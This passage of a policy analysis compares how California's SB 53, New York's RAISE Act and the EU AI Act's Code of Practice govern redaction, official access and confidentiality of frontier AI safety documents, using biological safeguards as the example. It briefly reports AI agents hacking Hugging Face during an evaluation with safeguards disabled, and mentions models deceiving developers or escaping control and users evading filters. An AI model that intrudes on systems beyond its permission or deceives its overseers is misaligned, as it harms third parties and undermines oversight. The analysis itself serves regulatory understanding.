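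The statutory text is a better guide than summaries of it. New York's text leaves developers somewhat less room to be vague than California's, but only in the framework. Both states require only "summaries" in the transparency report, which contains a particular model's test results and safeguards.

New York can also more easily settle how much detail is enough. DIGIT, the new office that administers the RAISE Act, can write rules to implement it and may consider additional publication requirements. SB 53 gives no California agency similar power over the content of frameworks. The rules it authorizes concern which federal standards can replace the state's incident reporting. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California must make early in implementing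 the law. Without a rule, the Attorney General and the courts would have to decide how much detail is enough.

### Leaving details out without redacting them

The transparency report requires only summaries, so developers may seldom need the redaction clause. If a company summarizes a 200-page internal report on a model's biological tests in four pages of its system card, it has not redacted the details it left out. Neither law defines "redaction", but the clause covers redactions "to" a document that the developer publishes, which suggests that it applies to text cut from that document and not to material the developer never included.

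The line is less clear if a developer drafts a paragraph on its filter's failure rate and its lawyers delete it the day before release. This is arguably a redaction, because the text was once part of the document. But the developer could reply that the published version was the only document it produced to comply with the law. An outsider would probably never learn that the paragraph had existed.

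| | Marked redaction | Silent omission |
|---|---|---|
| Ground | One of the grounds in the clause | None, if the law does not require the detail |
| Notice to readers | Character and justification, as far as the concern allows | None |
| Keeping the text | Five years | No duty under the clause |
| Main legal risk | Removing more than is necessary | An incomplete document or a misleading statement |

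These rules put a heavier burden on developers that disclose more. A developer that publishes a sample test question with two steps blacked out, as STREAM recommends, must justify the redaction and keep the redacted steps for five years, while a developer that publishes no sample question has neither duty. A sentence in California's law encourages, but does not require, developers to match or exceed industry best practices in their transparency reports. New York's law does not include that sentence.

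A large developer cannot simply leave out an item that the law requires. If it assessed a model's biological risk under its framework, its transparency report must summarize both the assessment and the results, unless the developer has a ground for redacting the results and gives notice. But it could report the results in one sentence and leave out the scores behind them.

### When an omission becomes misleading

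Both laws prohibit any frontier developer from making a "materially false or misleading" statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they have implemented and complied with their frameworks. The rule applies to statements outside published frameworks and reports, so it could also cover a blog post or an interview.

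The rule applies to statements, so a developer that publishes nothing about its filter's failure rate has not clearly broken it. But an omission becomes a problem when it makes something the developer did publish misleading. Suppose internal tests show that a filter misses three in ten dangerous biological requests. The statement "Our filters block requests for help with biological weapons" would be open to challenge as misleading. "Our filters are one of several measures and do not catch everything" would probably be safe, even though it doesn't tell readers how often the filters fail.

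Similarly, a developer's statement that a model scored below its biological threshold would be misleading if it omitted that refusal training was active during the test, even if the score was accurate.

A redaction notice is also a statement about how the developer manages risk. If a company removed an embarrassing failure rate and cited public safety as the reason, an attorney general could argue that the notice was misleading. Such a claim may be the best legal check on redactions made under a pretext, but it would be hard to prove because the attorney general would need the removed text and evidence of why the company removed it.

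The laws make an exception for statements that the developer made in good faith and that were also reasonable under the circumstances. A company that relied on a careful test later shown to be wrong would have a strong defence. A company that sincerely believed its filter worked but never tested it might not, because its belief may have been unreasonable. A company that called its filter reliable while knowing it had a high failure rate would struggle to claim good faith.

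The exception covers only statements. The redaction clause has no equivalent defence for a developer that honestly misjudges how much text it needs to redact, although courts would presumably consider the developer's honesty when setting a penalty. This gives cautious lawyers another reason to leave details out. The false-statement rule has a similar effect, since a precise failure rate is far easier to get wrong than a statement that the company "uses filters".

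### Penalties and enforcement

California's Attorney General can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. New York's can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. In both states, these penalties apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller frontier developer that makes a misleading statement about biological risk breaks the law but does not face them. For a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of a year's revenue. Private individuals cannot sue under either state's disclosure rules.

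Both laws list the conduct that can lead to a penalty, and neither list names improper redaction. An attorney general would have to argue that a developer that redacted a framework or report excessively had failed to publish a "compliant document", which is listed. Martinez assumes this argument would work, and it should also cover redacting without the required notice. It fits poorly when a developer fails to keep the removed text, because that failure does not make the published document defective. The duty to keep that text, which makes it possible to check a redaction years later, therefore has no obvious penalty.

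Only California's law was in force during 2026. In February, the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, as Fortune (2026) reported. The complaint did not concern redaction. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, said SB 53 sets a low floor because a company only has to adopt a safety plan of its own choosing, be honest about it and follow it. If he is right, a developer can meet that standard with a framework so general that it contains nothing to redact.

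On 17 November 2026, New York Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit that will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act. Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) reports that her office has encouraged employees of AI companies to come forward with complaints. Employees are especially useful witnesses on redactions because some of them have seen the full text. In California, SB 53 protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they have reasonable cause to believe that their company has violated the law, including its redaction clause, and report it to the state's Attorney General.

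Neither state appears to have brought a case over a redaction or issued guidance on how to redact. The New York guidance described in the National Law Review's compliance guide covers matters such as registration and filing dates. The guide itself advises developers to include their redaction decisions in an inventory of the documents they must publish. A developer's best evidence that a redaction was necessary would be a record made at the time, with the reason for each redaction and the narrower ones the company considered.

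## Can California and New York officials read what was redacted?

No official in California or New York has an express right to read that record or the redacted text that the developer must keep for five years. Legislators in both states had earlier passed bills that granted such a right.

### What the earlier bills let officials see

California's legislature passed SB 1047, its first attempt to regulate frontier models, in August 2024. The final bill, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), would have required a developer to write a safety and security protocol before it began training a covered model. The developer would have had to publish a redacted copy and send the same copy to the Attorney General. The Attorney General could have obtained the unredacted version on request, without giving a reason or suspecting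 the developer of anything.

The bill also exempted any protocol disclosed to the Attorney General from the California Public Records Act. Otherwise, someone might have requested the state's copy to find out what a developer had removed.

New York's first version worked in much the same way. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025, S6953-B) defined "appropriate redactions" as those necessary to protect public safety, trade secrets, employee or customer privacy, or information controlled by state or federal law. Developers could have redacted for public safety only to the extent that they could reasonably predict the risk. The Attorney General and the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services would each have received the redacted protocol, and could have asked to see it with redactions "only to the extent required by federal law". A developer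 could therefore have hidden a trade secret from the public but not from these two offices. Classified information that a federal agency had shared for a biological test would have stayed hidden from the state as well.

Suppose a developer had redacted the list of biological agents that its filter recognizes, citing public safety. Under either bill, an official could have read the list and checked whether it was as sensitive as the developer claimed, or whether the developer was hiding that it was short and unimpressive.

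Both bills also required developers to record their safety tests in enough detail for a third party to repeat them, and to keep those records and the full protocol for as long as the model was in use plus five years. Neither bill expressly entitled officials to see the test records, but an investigator would have known that they existed. The current laws require developers to keep only the text they redacted, and only for five years. If that period starts at publication, a developer that redacts a system card in 2027 can discard the redacted text in 2032, even if the model is still on sale.

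### How the access right disappeared

California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the predecessor of SB 53. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53* (2025), quotes his reasons. He agreed that California needed safety protocols and enforceable consequences, but objected to a solution not based on an empirical analysis of AI systems and their capabilities. In the quoted passage, he does not object to letting the Attorney General read a protocol. Newsom then convened a group of experts, and Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, based SB 53 on their report.

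SB 53 already had its present redaction rules by July 2025, but the committee's description of them does not mention access for officials. The committee described the bill as a "light-touch approach" that relied on transparency. Three advocacy groups sponsored it: Encode Justice, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, and the California Chamber of Commerce and several technology trade associations opposed it unless it was amended. According to the committee, critics of AI safety rules argued that the evidence was too limited and that early safeguards could stifle innovation. The committee countered with a warning from the International AI Safety Report that waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared. The dispute was about whether to regulate at all, and the question of who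 should see redacted text does not seem to have been prominent.

The July version of the bill would have required developers to publish their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, with redactions where necessary. The enacted law instead requires them to send the state a confidential summary, without requiring them to publish the assessments.

In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul made changes to the act a condition of signing it in December 2025, according to Davis Polk. Her complaint that the bill lacked "adequate specificity" does not fit the access clause well, because the clause identified the officials, the document and the only redactions they would have to accept. *New York's RAISE Act*, a Mondaq article from the month after she signed, reports another aim that fits better, "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states", which meant matching California. President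 Trump had signed his executive order against state AI laws only days before she acted.

Legislators introduced the agreed amendment, S8828, on 6 January 2026 and finished passing it on 11 March, and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* repeals the entire article that the 2025 bill added to the General Business Law and replaces it with one modelled on California's law. The final act also lacks the audit and whistleblower provisions of earlier drafts, according to *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), from MultiState's newsletter on state legislation.

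The access right probably disappeared because California's law had nothing like it. That is an inference from how legislators replaced the text, and companies may also have asked for the change in private. But neither Hochul's published reasons nor the legislature's findings include an argument that officials should not see redacted safety information.

Read literally, the law may have given New York officials their access right for about a week in March 2026. The original act was to take effect on 19 March, ninety days after it became law, and Hochul signed the amendment postponing it to 2027 on 27 March.

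### Summaries that describe the repealed law

Many people looking up the RAISE Act will find accounts of the version that the legislature repealed. *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety And Education Act* (Touma, 2026), an alert from the law firm A&O Shearman, states that it relies on the text of S6953-B and promises an update once the final text is available. The Mondaq article is easier to misread. A note at the top says that it reflects the act as amended, and it gives the new $500 million revenue threshold, but it also describes safety and security protocols and a threshold of one hundred deaths or serious injuries, neither of which remains in the act. The article was based on an announced agreement and written before the amendment passed.

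A reader can spot an outdated summary by terms from the repealed text, such as "safety and security protocol", "critical harm" and "appropriate redactions", or by the old penalties of $10 million and $30 million. Section numbers don't distinguish the two versions, because both are article 44-B of the General Business Law and put their transparency requirements in section 1421. A developer that relies on the wrong version might prepare to hand over its full protocol to two state offices on request, and a member of the public might wrongly assume that a New York official has already checked the redactions.

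### What officials receive instead

Current law gives California and New York two kinds of confidential document: reports of critical safety incidents and summaries of risk from developers' internal use of their models. Developers do not have to send either state their frameworks or transparency reports, even the published versions. New York's legislators adapted most of these provisions from California's SB 53. The provisions in AGORA's copy of SB 53 match the codified section in CounselStack, a legal database.

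| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT, within the Department of Financial Services |
| Schedule for internal-use summaries | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that DIGIT agrees to |
| Staff who may see internal-use reports | Those with a specific need to know | Those authorized to know |
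| Sharing incident reports | Legislature, governor, federal government and appropriate state agencies | Other governmental entities; DIGIT must consider sending them to the Attorney General |
| Sharing internal-use summaries | No express provision | Same as incident reports |
| Public-records requests | Exempt | Exempt |
| Annual report on incidents | From 2027, anonymized and aggregated | From 2028, anonymized and aggregated, with any recommended changes to the law |

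An incident report contains little about safeguards. The reporting form must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether the event involved internal use of a model. An official could learn from the report that a biological safeguard had failed without learning how the safeguard worked or what the developer had previously said about it.

Many failures of biological safeguards would not qualify as critical safety incidents. Apart from one category for models that deceive their developers, an incident must involve actual harm, such as death, injury or the consequences of a catastrophic risk that has materialized. If a user gets past a filter, obtains dangerous instructions and is arrested before making anything, the developer probably has nothing to report. Both earlier bills also made a critical failure of technical controls reportable if it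 demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, which could have included a serious breakdown in a biological filter that hurt no one. When legislators dropped the older model, officials lost both this early warning and the right to read the protocol.

Internal-use summaries arrive regularly, even when nothing has gone wrong. They matter because developers often run more advanced models in-house than they sell, sometimes with weaker safeguards (Narayan 2026, *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*). Narayan's example is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents, mostly running on an unreleased research model, hacked into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that would normally have blocked this.

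Developers may do something similar when they test how much a model could help with biology, and a summary could tell officials who inside the company can use the unfiltered version. But a developer sends summaries only of assessments it has made. If it has assessed the risk of an internal model escaping its control but not the risk of an employee misusing the model for biology, the summary may not mention biology. It is even less likely to describe the filters on a public product.

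New York developers must file within thirty days of the end of each calendar quarter, according to guidance that the National Law Review describes. They need DIGIT's agreement to use another schedule, while California developers only have to choose a reasonable schedule and notify the state in writing.

The difference in sharing matters more, because in both states the office that receives the reports is not the one that sues. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) notes that the Attorney General's AI unit is separate from DIGIT. New York's legislators dealt with the split between offices by directing DIGIT to consider passing both kinds of document to the Attorney General. California's sharing provision covers incident reports and reports from employees, but not internal-use summaries. The Office of Emergency Services might still be able to send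 a summary to the Attorney General on the ground that an enforcement lawyer has a "specific need to know", but the law is unclear on this. Narayan proposes that states share such reports with each other through a platform that financial regulators already use.

Journalists and outside researchers cannot get the documents through public-records requests in either state, though a drafting error complicates this in New York. The state's exemption covers internal-use reports filed under section 1421, but the duty to file them is in section 1422. The legislature evidently copied the cross-reference from California, where the filing and publication duties share a section. A court would probably read the exemption as the legislature intended, since section 1422 requires a confidential way to submit the summaries.

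### Obtaining the text through an investigation

The redaction clauses do not mention government demands for information or make the removed text privileged. An attorney general investigating a developer can therefore use the same powers as in any other consumer or business case.

In California, Government Code section 11180 and the sections after it let the head of a state department, including the Attorney General, investigate possible violations of law and subpoena documents before filing a lawsuit. In New York, section 63(12) of the Executive Law lets the Attorney General issue subpoenas when investigating repeated or persistent fraud or illegality in business. A single misleading notice could count as "repeated" because the statute's definition includes conduct that affects more than one person, and a published framework has many readers. The RAISE Act also states that it does not limit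 rights and remedies under other law. In either state, an attorney general who sues can request the redacted text in pretrial discovery.

A developer's reasons for redacting safeguard details would be much weaker as reasons to refuse a subpoena. Showing a filter's settings to a few state lawyers does not endanger the public the way posting them online might. Courts regularly handle trade secrets under orders that restrict who may see them, and California's trade secret privilege does not apply where it would tend to conceal fraud. A developer would have a better case for withholding information that federal law forbids it to share, such as classified details of a biological test.

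A subpoena could also cover more than the access rights in the earlier bills. Those rights covered the safety protocol and, in California, the auditor's report. An investigator can ask for drafts, internal test results and emails about why the developer removed a passage, which are the best evidence of whether it did so for safety or to avoid embarrassment. The investigator can also ask for details the developer never put in the document, though these laws don't require the developer to have kept them.

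However, an investigation needs a reason to begin. Courts give state investigators considerable freedom, but New York's generally expect some factual basis for an inquiry and a reasonable connection between the inquiry and the documents requested. A notice that reads "we removed details of filter coverage to protect public safety" looks the same whether or not it is honest. Suspicion would more likely come from a contradiction between two published documents, a safeguard failure that became public, or an employee. SB 53 protects employees who report violations, but the RAISE Act has no such protection, so employees in New York depend on the state's general whistleblower law.

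Developers could argue that legislators who removed an access right did not want officials to have the text. This argument is stronger in New York, where the legislature repealed a right it had already enacted, than in California, where the right never became law. Even in New York, it supports only the conclusion that officials no longer have a standing right to read the text without giving a reason. It would be odd for a legislature to make companies preserve redacted text for five years if no official could ever demand it. No court in either state has ruled on this.

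### What New York's office could require by rule

New York could also obtain the text through DIGIT's power to make rules, an option California lacks. Section 1429 of the RAISE Act, which grants that power, lists sending frontier AI frameworks to the office among the further requirements that DIGIT "may consider".

The section does not specify whether the office would receive the full text or the redacted one. The act's definitions favour the full text, because a frontier AI framework "means documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risk, whether or not the developer has published them in full. The right to redact applies only to publication. A developer could argue that the framework is only what appears on its website, or that the power to "consider" a requirement does not include the power to impose one. The second argument is weak because the same section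 authorizes rules, but a careful rule would still use the word "unredacted".

Keeping an unredacted framework confidential would be harder, because the act's public-records exemption covers incident reports and internal-use reports but not frameworks. A framework in DIGIT's files would depend on the general exceptions in New York's Freedom of Information Law, including those for trade secrets and for records whose release could endanger someone's life or safety. These exceptions would probably protect the most hazardous biological details, but they offer less certainty than the specific exemption in SB 1047. The legislature would have to add a similar exemption, because an agency cannot create one by rule.

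DIGIT might also try to collect safety documents through the registration statement that every large developer must file before operating in the state. The statement must contain "all the information required by the office", but the contents the act specifically lists are names, addresses, owners and contacts, and a court might well decide that the office cannot use the form to collect safety documents. Each developer must also name a person to receive inquiries from the office and other government bodies, but the act does not state that this person has to answer them.

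DIGIT does not appear to have proposed any rule on unredacted frameworks. The National Law Review's guide of 30 November 2026 does not list filing them among developers' main duties. The office is also very new. In September, Spangler (2026) reported its first full-time hire in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, along with the governor's remark that the state could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch". A right to read a biological safeguard's details is of little use to an office without staff who understand them.

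Some of that expertise may come from the new New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, which has $55 million in donations and capital. The Paypers reports that the centre will work with DIGIT to review the safety frameworks "submitted by companies". The act only requires companies to publish their frameworks, so that phrase may be loose wording, or it may refer to a future rule under section 1429. If the centre sees only what developers publish on their websites, its reviewers will read the same redacted text as the public.

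California has no office with comparable rulemaking power. Its Department of Technology must recommend updates each year from 2027, but only to the definitions of "frontier model," "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer." California would need a new law to give its officials a standing right to read redacted text. New York's DIGIT could recommend the same change in its first annual report in 2028.

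## What does the EU AI Office receive, and how is it kept confidential?

A company that has signed the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice sends the AI Office its full documents and publishes only summaries, if it publishes anything. The AI Office can therefore read about a biological safeguard without first suspecting a violation, whereas officials in California and New York normally read the same redacted documents as everyone else. However, the public may see less than under the state laws, and depends more on the AI Office to notice a weak safeguard.

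### What signatories send

Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code, the first document a signatory must send the AI Office is its safety framework. The company must confirm the framework (approve it through its own internal procedures) at least two weeks before a model goes on sale. Under Measure 1.4, it must send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming it. The framework contains the company's risk tiers, a general description of the safeguards it would need at each one, and an estimate of when a model will pass the highest tier reached so far. The AI Office might learn, for example, that a company expects to reach its next biological threshold within a year.

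The Model Report must contain much more. Measure 7.3 requires all test results relevant to the model's systemic risks, with an account of how the company ran and scored the tests. The company must describe every safety measure it uses, the limitations of each, and how well the measures hold up against users who try to defeat them. It must also compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from the model when evaluators have done their best to bring out its full abilities. For biology, that comparison shows how much of the reduction in risk depends on the filters and refusal training.

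The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and more if the AI Office asks. Because the samples are random, a company cannot pick the most reassuring ones. The report also lists the topics the company intends the model to refuse.

Under Measure 10.1, signatories must keep detailed descriptions of their tests and safety measures, separate from the Model Report, for at least ten years after release and provide them to the AI Office on request. The states' five-year rule covers only redacted text. If a biological filter on a model released in 2027 turns out in 2035 to have been badly designed, the AI Office can still ask for the developer's detailed description of it.

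Under Measure 7.7, a signatory may redact the Model Report only where national security laws that apply to it require the redaction. It cannot withhold a filter's failure rate because it is a trade secret, or a laboratory step because it is dangerous. The exception resembles the one for federal law in New York's repealed 2025 act. The Code's exception would most clearly apply to a test that an American company designed using classified information from the US government. The Code does not define "national security laws", so a company might also cite export controls on technical data about dangerous pathogens.

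Small and medium-sized companies may include less detail. Signatories must attach any available reports from outside evaluators, but only as far as existing confidentiality duties allow, so a contract with a biology laboratory could keep the laboratory's report out of the file.

A company may also send the Model Report up to fifteen business days late if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith. In the meantime, it must send an interim report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable, but the report need not include test results or describe the safeguards. A model could therefore be on sale for three weeks before the AI Office learns how its biological filters work. The Code also does not require companies to get the AI Office's approval before releasing a model.

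| Information | AI Office | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Full text within five business days of confirmation | Summary, if necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| Test results | All relevant results, by release or up to fifteen business days later | High-level description, on the same condition |
| Test inputs and outputs | At least five random samples per relevant test, more on request | No requirement |
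| Safeguards | All of them, with their limitations; detailed records on request for ten years | High-level description, on the same condition |

### When the report itself is hazardous

A complete Model Report on biology can contain the details that a developer has most reason to keep from the public. If evaluators ask a version of the model without refusal training open-ended questions about producing a pathogen, five random samples from that test could include correct and dangerous answers. Samples from a multiple-choice test are less of a problem because each output may be a single letter, but the questions may still be sensitive.

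The account of safeguards is hazardous in another way. If a company honestly describes its filters' limitations, it may reveal which kinds of dangerous request they tend to miss, and an attacker who read the description would know where to start. Incident reports can be more hazardous, because after a serious incident a signatory must explain its cause, including the inputs the user entered and how they got around the safeguards. Signatories may redact these reports only as far as other EU law requires.

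Removing this material would make the report safer to store but much less useful, because the AI Office cannot tell whether a biological test was hard enough from its title and score alone. A company can somewhat limit the exposure, since a Model Report may refer to information already sent in another filing. The company could presumably also put the most dangerous samples in a separate file that fewer officials open, though the Code does not require this.

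The AI Office also collects reports from many companies. Anyone who broke into its files could learn the weaknesses of several developers' biological filters at once, which makes the office a more attractive target than any single developer.

### How the documents travel and who may read them

Companies must send their frameworks and Model Reports through EU SEND, an online platform for submitting documents, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The Commission states that the platform protects the confidentiality, integrity and authenticity of submissions. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out how the Commission evaluates models and conducts cases that may end in a fine, allows companies to use registered mail or hand delivery in formal proceedings only if digital transmission is impossible or exceedingly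 difficult. A company that merely distrusted the platform would probably not qualify for this exception.

Once a document arrives, Article 78 of the AI Act governs its confidentiality. A recital in the Code confirms that this covers whatever signatories send under the safety chapter. The European Union's *Article 78 Confidentiality* applies to the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act. They must protect, in particular:

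- intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets, including source code
- the effective implementation of the Act, especially inspections, investigations and audits
- public and national security
- criminal and administrative proceedings
- classified information

For biological safeguards, public security is as important a reason for confidentiality as commercial interest. A laboratory procedure in a test sample may have no commercial value, or may belong to an outside laboratory, but officials must still protect it because it is dangerous. Trade secret protection has exceptions under the EU's Trade Secrets Directive for journalism and for exposing wrongdoing in the public interest.

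Article 78 also limits authorities to requesting data that is "strictly necessary" to assess risk and exercise their powers. This hardly affects the Model Report, which signatories have agreed to send without being asked, but it matters when the AI Office requests more information. An official who asked for a company's entire set of biological test questions would need to explain why a larger random sample would not be enough. The Code's separate Transparency chapter (European Commission, 2025) sets the same limit on requests for a model's general technical documentation.

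Article 78 requires authorities to put "adequate and effective" cybersecurity measures in place and delete data as soon as they no longer need it. It doesn't specify a security standard or require stricter protection for hazardous biology than for ordinary business secrets. The Commission could reasonably keep evidence for as long as it can fine a company. It has five years from the conduct in question to do so, and each investigative step restarts that period, up to a normal maximum of ten years.

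Authorities other than the AI Office may read confidential documents. Article 78 leaves EU and national authorities free to exchange information and issue warnings. The Commission and member states may also share confidential information with regulators outside the EU when necessary, if a confidentiality arrangement with those regulators guarantees adequate protection. Under such an arrangement, the Commission could in principle discuss a biological safeguard with an American regulator. It is unclear whether a state office such as New York's DIGIT would count as a "regulatory authority" of another country.

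The Commission may appoint outside experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. Before appointing experts, it must check that they have access to proper security protocols, and it can end an appointment if the expert fails to protect confidential information. It must also consider any contracts the expert had with AI developers in at least the previous twelve months. This check could reduce the number of eligible experts, because biologists who know how to test these models may well have worked for one of the few companies that build them.

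In a formal case, outside lawyers and technical experts for a company facing a possible fine may read unredacted documents in the Commission's file, under strict terms of disclosure. If the file contained a competitor's Model Report, these advisers might see it. The Commission can refuse access in exceptional circumstances, weighing the accused company's right to be heard against the harm to whoever submitted the document. That test does not consider danger to the public, although Article 78 separately requires officials to protect public security. The Commission may also limit reading to its own premises, which would suit a document containing hazardous biological details.

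The confidentiality duties in Article 78 of the AI Act apply from 2 August 2025, according to the European Union's *Article 113*, which sets the Act's dates. Most of the Act, including most of the chapter that contains Article 78, applies from 2 August 2026. Accounts differ on when the confidentiality duties began, but the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Early application of the AI Act* also gives the 2025 date. The obligations for general-purpose models began on the same day, so companies that sent documents during the first year were protected by Article 78.

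### What the public summary must contain

Measure 10.2 requires signatories to publish their summaries only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. A summary of a Model Report must include high-level descriptions of the risk assessment results and the safeguards. Signatories may remove details to avoid undermining their safeguards and to protect sensitive commercial information.

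Those two grounds cover less than the redaction clauses in California and New York, which also list public safety and national security. This makes little practical difference, since a summary need not contain any hazardous biology. The larger difference is that signatories do not have to mark what they removed or give a reason. A reader of a European summary may not know that a paragraph on filter failures was removed, although the AI Office can compare the summary with the full report.

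The company first decides whether publication is "necessary", and it could argue that publication never is, because the AI Office already has everything. That reading would leave Measure 10.2 with almost no effect. Under the Code, signatories should also interpret its measures in light of their purpose of assessing and reducing systemic risk. Publishing a high-level description of what a filter covers fits that purpose well, because outside biologists can notice a subject the filter misses.

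The "similarly safe or safer" exemption depends on comparing a model with a reference model. The reference can be a model that went on sale before the Code appeared in July 2025, or one that has completed the full risk assessment and whose Model Report the AI Office has received. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, argued that these conditions significantly reduce public scrutiny of companies' safety practices. It also judged the chapter's risk management measures far more rigorous than current industry practice, so its complaint is about what outsiders can see.

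The public can also learn about a model from independent evaluators. To monitor a model after release, signatories must give an adequate number of evaluators free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer. A signatory may not retaliate against evaluators who follow its published rules for disclosing vulnerabilities. It also may not delay publication of their findings for more than thirty business days, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for example because publication would materially increase the risk. An evaluator could therefore publish the overall failure rate of a biological filter even if the developer left it out of its summary, but a list of the requests that got through could justify a longer delay.

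### Asking the Commission for a copy

Under the EU's 2001 regulation on public access to documents, anyone living in the EU can ask the Commission for a document it holds, including one that a company wrote. The two states exempt their confidential AI filings from public-records requests outright.

The Commission must refuse a request for a document if releasing it would undermine public security, and no public interest can override this exception. It would protect a laboratory procedure or the known gaps in a filter. The Commission must also refuse if release would harm a company's commercial interests or the purpose of an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. A filter's overall failure rate would probably fall under the commercial exception, so a requester could argue that the public interest justifies releasing it. If only part of a document is sensitive,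 the Commission must release the rest.

EU courts allow the Commission to presume that documents in cartel and merger files are confidential, without examining each one. But in 2020 the Court of Justice upheld the European Medicines Agency's decision to release most of a clinical study report, rejecting a challenge by the drug company PTC Therapeutics. The court held that the agency did not have to presume the whole report was confidential, and that the company had to show specifically what harm release would cause.

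Like a clinical study report, a Model Report presents a company's safety evidence about its own product. Once the Commission opens a case against the developer, the report becomes part of an investigation file, which makes a refusal to disclose it easier to defend. No EU court appears to have ruled on a request for a Model Report. A requester who is refused can ask the Commission to reconsider, and then go to court or to the European Ombudsman.

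### Companies that did not sign

The AI Act still requires a company that has not signed the Code to evaluate its model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. According to the Commission's guidelines, the company must also tell the AI Office, through the same platform, how it intends to comply. But it has not promised to send an unredacted framework, a Model Report or random test samples.

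If a company has not signed the Code of Practice, the AI Office will have to request most of what it learns about the company's safeguards. The Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to keep technical documentation that describes in detail how they evaluated the model and, where applicable, how they tested it against hostile users. The Commission can demand this documentation and any further information it needs to check compliance. The "strictly necessary" limit has more effect here than for signatories, because officials must justify each item instead of receiving a standard package. They could reasonably point to the Code as a guide to what is necessary. CSET expects the Code to indicate the depth and rigour that regulators will want from companies that choose other ways to comply.

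The public gets even less from companies that have not signed the Code of Practice. Measure 10.2 does not bind them, and the Act itself requires a public summary of the content used to train the model, but not of safety measures. Meta has not signed, so it has no duty under EU law to publish anything about its biological safeguards.

### Does Article 78 favour secrecy?

In *Secrecy Without Oversight*, a 2025 post on the Oxford Business Law Blog, Gauci argues that Article 78 favours companies over regulators. Authorities have to show that a request is strictly necessary, a standard the Act does not define, but a company can often obstruct or delay access merely by claiming that something is a trade secret. Regulators would then have to litigate for material they need, with no built-in procedure for settling the dispute.

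Gauci relies on a February 2025 judgment of the Court of Justice, *CK v Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, about a company that refused to explain a credit score. The court held that a trade secret claim does not automatically defeat a person's right to an explanation, and that an authority or court must weigh the two interests. Gauci would go further and require companies to prove that disclosure would cause specific harm. He proposes giving companies thirty days to justify each claim, after which regulators would automatically get access to the material in a secure setting.

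Part of the argument relies on Gauci's quotation of Article 78 as requiring that confidentiality "must not prevent or hinder effective enforcement", but the enacted article contains no such phrase. It lists the Act's effective implementation among the interests that confidentiality should protect. This correction only partly helps defenders of Article 78, because the missing phrase would have given regulators a clear rule for resolving conflicts in their favour.

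Article 78 regulates what officials do with information after they obtain it and does not give companies a right to withhold anything. Under the Act's provisions on general-purpose models, companies are expected to hand over trade secrets, since officials must treat documentation, "including trade secrets", in accordance with Article 78. Signatories have also agreed to send their Model Reports without commercial redactions. An unfounded secrecy claim could still delay a request to a company that has not signed, but refusing to answer can lead to a fine.

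The July 2026 implementing regulation supplies some of the procedure that Gauci found missing. It has been in force since 10 August, according to the European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). In formal cases, the Commission may set a deadline for a company to justify each secrecy claim, and may require a clearly redacted version with a short description of each removed item. If the company does not comply, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. It can also disclose confidential material if there is an overriding interest in doing so, after giving the company at least a week to object.

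This process is stricter than anything in the state laws, but it applies only once the Commission has opened proceedings that could lead to a fine. It doesn't cover the published summary or a Model Report that the AI Office keeps on file and that raises no concern. The regulation also doesn't help the national authorities that supervise most other AI products, which are Gauci's main concern. His criticism is stronger for those authorities than for biological safeguards in general-purpose models.

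The full report stays secret from the public, and Article 78 does not require the AI Office to tell anyone whether a company's published summary is a fair account of it. Outsiders have to trust that the office's staff read the reports closely and understand them. In July 2025, the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people. By the spring or summer of 2026, 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Those 40 also cover cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control, so only some of them can be specialists in biology.

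### What the Commission has asked for since August 2026

With its enforcement powers in effect, the Commission can demand information, test a model itself, require a company to reduce risks, restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026), it prefers to start with informal technical discussions with companies and use formal powers if these are not enough. Testing is especially useful for checking a Model Report. The Commission can ask for access as deep as a developer's own employees have, and can require the developer to switch off logging of what the evaluators do. This way, officials could check a claimed failure rate for a biological filter without the company seeing their test questions.

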